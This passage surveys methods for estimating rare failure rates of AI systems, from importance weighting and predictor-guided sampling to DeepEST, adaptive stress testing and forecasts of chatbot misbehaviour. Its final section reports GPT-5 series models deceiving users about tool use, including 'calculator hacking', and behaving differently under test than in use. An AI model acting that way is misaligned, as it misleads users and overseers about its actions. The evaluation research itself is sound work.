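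Sampling in proportion to use takes many tests when failures are rare. Musa and Ackerman describe a project that saved time by avoiding repetitive tests. Its testers assumed that this made failures turn up twice as fast as in use, so they halved the measured failure rate. Importance weighting makes a similar correction separately for each test.

### Weighting a failure by how common its conditions are

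Suppose a driving system makes 99% of its trips on dry roads, where it fails with probability 0.001, and 1% in rain, where it fails with probability 0.2. A tester simulates 1,000 trips of each kind. On average, one dry trip and 200 rainy ones fail, so the raw failure share is 201/2,000, or 10.05%.

The weight of a test is

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

where p(x) is the share of such conditions in use and q(x) is their share in the tests. A dry trip has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and a rainy one 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The weighted estimate is (1 × 1.98 + 200 × 0.02)/2,000, or 0.299%. This agrees with the true rate of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2, while the raw share is about 34 times too high. Rain still causes two-thirds of the failures in use, so the tester was right to worry about it.

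Weighting removes the bias but doesn't make the estimate precise. The tester could easily have seen zero or two failures on dry roads, which would have made the estimate 0.20% or 0.40%. The estimate's standard error is 0.10 percentage points, only slightly better than the 0.12 points from 2,000 trips sampled in proportion to use. The tester found many failures in the thousand rainy trips, but these trips did little to make the estimate more precise because the main uncertainty was about dry roads.

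The tester also has to know q(x). A genetic algorithm breeds each test from earlier results, so it is hard to calculate how likely it was to produce a particular test. For most searches, testers therefore can't simply weight the failures afterwards. They need a method that looks for failures but picks its tests with known probabilities.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, designed such a method and tried it on two simulated agents. One drives a car round a track and fails if it hits a wall, and the other controls a humanoid robot and fails if the robot falls. The test cases are track shapes for the car and starting poses for the robot. A typical humanoid agent fell in about one in 110,000 random episodes, so even 300,000 random episodes, more than it was trained on, would include no falls about 7% of the time.

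Failures this rare provide almost no examples for training a predictor. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on the agent's training log, as INDAGO later did, since earlier versions of the agent had failed much more often. The network predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions, how far training had progressed and how random the agent's actions were.

To find a failure, the method repeatedly runs the riskiest-looking of 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses. To estimate the failure rate, it works differently:

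1. Draw a random start x from the profile.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted probability of failure. Otherwise, draw again.
3. Run the agent, and count a failure as 1/√f(x).
4. Average these counts over all runs, and multiply by the average of √f(x) over many random starts. This last average needs no further runs.

Uesato and colleagues prove that weighting by the square root of the predicted failure probability gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are correct. For the driving system above, 12.5% of the tests would then be in rain, compared with 1% of driving in use and 50% of the tests in the even split. The standard error for 2,000 tests would fall to 0.08 percentage points. Sampling in proportion to use would need about 2.3 times as many tests to match that.

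The savings were much larger for the two agents. The first two rows of the table are medians over five agents of each kind. The last two show how many runs were needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Average number of runs needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
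| Failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor cut the number of runs needed to find a first failure by a factor of 198 in driving and 3,100 for the humanoid, but it cut the number needed to estimate the failure rate by factors of only 14 and 34. An estimate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes much to the rate, whereas a search can stop at the failure that is easiest to find.

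The method depends on earlier versions of the agent failing in ways related to those of the final version. The predictions can be ten times too high everywhere without doing harm, since only their relative sizes matter. But the final agent may have acquired a weakness that earlier versions lacked. When Xu and colleagues re-ran their log, some driving configurations began to fail, which suggests that this happens.

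A wrong prediction can make the estimate very unstable, although it doesn't bias the estimate as long as the predicted probability is above zero. If the predictor gives a dangerous pose a failure probability of one in a million, the method keeps that pose only once in 1,000 draws and then counts a failure there as 1,000. Most estimates would miss the pose and come out too low, and a few would be far too high. Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against 5 million random driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs, which is strong evidence that this didn't happen for these agents.

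But those runs used the same simulators and random starts. The tracks came from a generator and the poses from the movements of another trained agent, so the rates apply to those distributions and not to real use.

If the simulator measures how close each run came to failure, subset simulation is an alternative. It splits a rare event into steps, such as a gap below 2 m, then below 1 m given that it is below 2 m, and so on down to a collision. Four steps with a probability of 0.1 each give a collision probability of 1 in 10,000, and each step is common enough to estimate with a moderate number of runs. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system tests, already use such techniques but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many parameters. Uesato and colleagues point out that these methods don't work well when the only result is pass or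 fail.

### Sampling recorded inputs

Labelling a random sample of a classifier's recorded inputs gives an estimate of its accuracy, but if the classifier is good, nearly all the labels will confirm correct answers. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a method that is meant to find many mistakes and estimate the accuracy with the same labels.

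DeepEST picks images one at a time. With probability 0.8 it favours images that look suspicious, for example because the classifier's confidence is low, and with probability 0.2 it picks at random. Every image therefore keeps some chance of selection, and DeepEST can correct for the uneven sampling. After picking the k-th image from a pool of N, it estimates the error rate as

z = (y₁ + … + yₖ₋₁ + yₖ/q)/N

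where y is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and q is the probability with which it picked the latest image. The final estimate is the average over all picks.

Guerriero and colleagues labelled 200 images per run and repeated each experiment 30 times. The table compares random sampling with two variants of DeepEST, one of which uses only the classifier's confidence. The other combines confidence with the distance between the image's activations and those of the training images, so it needs access to the network's internals. Relative precision is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of DeepEST, so values above 1 favour DeepEST.

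| Classifier (accuracy) | Mistakes, random | Mistakes, confidence | Precision, confidence | Mistakes, combined | Precision, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, digits (99.1%) | 1.9 | 44.6 | 0.81 | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| LeNet5, digits (98.7%) | 2.8 | 65.1 | 0.63 | 24.1 | 16.8 |
| ConvNet12, Cifar-10 (80.7%) | 37.9 | 106.1 | 0.63 | 70.8 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, Cifar-10 (93.6%) | 12.6 | 85.0 | 0.14 | 24.9 | 0.51 |
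| VGG16, Cifar-100 (70.5%) | 57.3 | 131.2 | 0.30 | 108.7 | 0.69 |

Guerriero and colleagues report that DeepEST finds up to 30 times as many mistakes as existing methods, with estimates of similar or better precision. But the variant that found the most mistakes gave less precise estimates than random sampling for all five classifiers. With 30 repetitions, precision ratios between about 0.5 and 2 relative to random sampling could be due to chance, but 0.14 and 0.30 are clearly worse. At 0.14, a random sample of about 28 images would have been as precise as DeepEST's 200. The combined variant, which a strict black-box tester can't use, found more mistakes than random sampling and gave more precise estimates for three classifiers.

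Confident mistakes, which uncertainty scores tend to miss, probably explain the loss of precision. DeepEST can select them only through its random picks, so q is about 0.2/N. One such mistake among 200 images adds about 2.5 percentage points to the estimated error rate, compared with 0.5 points under random sampling.

Other methods aim only for a representative sample. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) chooses a sample that resembles the whole collection in the network's last hidden layer. In Guerriero and colleagues' experiments, this method found about as few mistakes as random sampling. *DeepSample* (2024) adds five sampling techniques and also covers networks that predict a number instead of a label.

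The "operational" images in the DeepEST experiments were the standard test sets, so the experiments don't show whether the estimates stay accurate when the inputs change. For example, an estimate that is accurate for summer photographs could be wrong for winter ones.

### The most likely path to a collision

A tester without the means to estimate a failure rate can at least look for the failures that are most likely to happen. Almost any driving system will crash if another car swerves into its lane at the last moment, and a search that ignores probability may return nothing else. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe in detail, looks for the sequence of disturbances x₁, x₂ and so on that leads to a failure and has the highest probability

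∏ₜ p(xₜ | sₜ)

where sₜ is the situation at step t. A reinforcement learning algorithm chooses the disturbances. At every step it receives log p(xₜ | sₜ) as a reward, and at the end it receives either a bonus for a failure or a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed one. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so three slightly odd manoeuvres with a probability of 0.1 each (0.001 together) score better than one wild manoeuvre with a probability of 0.0001.

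Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, and their probabilities came from a model based on US radar data. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters, while random simulation found none in the same computing time.

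Neither the 18% nor the truck's 94.6% is a collision risk. A later version of ACAS X had a near collision in only 0.017% of almost six million encounters from the same air-traffic model. The probability of the most likely path isn't the risk either, because a failure can have many paths. A failure with 5,000 paths, each with a probability of one in a million, has a total probability of 0.5%, 50 times that of a failure with a single path of probability one in 10,000.

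The probabilities are still useful for judging which failures deserve attention. In one encounter, three aircraft received conflicting messages and flew at the same climb rate towards a near collision. This path was far more probable than most of the others that Lee and colleagues describe, and the developers confirmed that they knew about the problem and were working on it. However, the probabilities depend on how accurately the simulator models pilots. It left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so Lee and colleagues consider sudden manoeuvres even rarer than the model implies.

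The search also does not always find the most likely failures. In the truck experiment, the generative network produced likelier collisions than adaptive stress testing did, with an average log-probability of −1,491 compared with −2,870. The failures from adaptive stress testing also tended to repeat one pattern.

### When the profile is wrong

If it rains on 5% of trips instead of 1%, the driving system's failure rate is 1.095%, nearly four times the estimate. More tests can't correct this, because the failure probabilities for dry and wet roads were right and only the assumed frequency of rain was wrong. If the tester kept the results for each condition separate, they can correct the estimate by changing the weights, without repeating the tests.

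The exact profile is hard to know before release, as *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) notes, and a usage log gives only a rough estimate. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) includes this uncertainty in the failure estimate by using the imprecise Dirichlet model, which adds a few imaginary observations to the log and considers every way of dividing them among the conditions. Suppose a log of 100 trips includes one in rain. Adding two imaginary trips puts the share of rain between 1/102 (if both are dry) and 3/102 (if both are rainy). The estimated failure rate then lies between 0.30% and 0.69%, even if the tester knows the exact failure probability for each condition.

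Rare events in the profile are a bigger problem. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares two models of how human drivers deviate from their usual behaviour. The model that used a normal distribution produced no crashes in 35.3 million simulated miles, although the real rate of about two per million miles implies about 70. The other model, in which large deviations are still rare but much more common than under a normal distribution, matched the real crash rate. A tester who used the first model would underestimate how often a self-driving car has to cope with human drivers' mistakes.

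Some researchers therefore check or adjust their simulated traffic against crash records. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, simulated traffic at a roundabout had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in reality. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adjusts how often simulated drivers make each kind of error until the mix of crashes matches real statistics. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* makes some surrounding drivers behave dangerously and uses importance weights to recover the tested car's accident rate.

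*TeraSim* (2025) estimates that the open-source driving software Autoware crashes 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, over 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. But realistic crash rates for simulated people don't show that the simulation is realistic for the tested car, so Autoware's crash rate on real roads could differ. Autoware also received the true positions of all surrounding objects, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by poor perception. The estimate would be more convincing if it were compared with Autoware's record on real roads.

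The estimate is most misleading when the profile leaves out the region where the failures lie. Suppose 0.5% of the trips are in snow, replacing dry ones, and the system fails on half of them. The true failure rate is then about 0.55%, but a tester whose profile omits snow still gets 0.299%, with a confidence interval that doesn't account for the omission. If the profile includes snow but the tests don't, the tester can notice the gap and fill it, but only records from use are likely to reveal a gap in the profile itself.

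The way a system is used can also change after release. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) cautions that the operational profile may differ from the existing training and test data and may change over time. Developers therefore need to date each estimate and periodically compare new inputs with the old profile.

### Forecasts checked against real use

The most direct check is to predict a failure rate before release and measure it afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for GPT-5 series chatbots in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer, and had the new model write a new one. Another language model judged whether the new answer showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After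 release, the same judge examined the new model's real conversations.

Across three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, and the average error was a factor of 1.75. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the predicted direction of change was correct 84% of the time.

Williams and colleagues also tried to forecast the changes from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts resemble the results of a search for failures, since they were chosen for causing trouble. Forecasts based on them were correct about the direction of change in 54% of cases, little better than chance, while forecasts based on ordinary conversations were correct in 92% for the same kinds of misbehaviour. A collection of known failures can therefore be a poor guide even to whether a system is getting better or worse in use.

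The forecasts did less well when compared with a simpler method, which assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as frequent as it was in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than this method for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and no more accurate overall. They helped mainly where the rate changed substantially.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they re-ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Differences between the test set-up and the live product accounted for most of the largest errors, while changes in what users asked would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5. An estimate can therefore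 be wrong even with an accurate profile of use if the system behaves differently under test.

The same judge produced both the forecast and the real rate, so the two could agree even if both missed a kind of misbehaviour that the judge overlooks. The data also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to them.

Plain sampling is unlikely to find very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small test set to the much larger number of queries in use, but assumes that both come from the same distribution. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the bias, on the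 same principle as the weights for rain. This method would still miss failures that only a new product feature makes possible, because no earlier conversation contains them.
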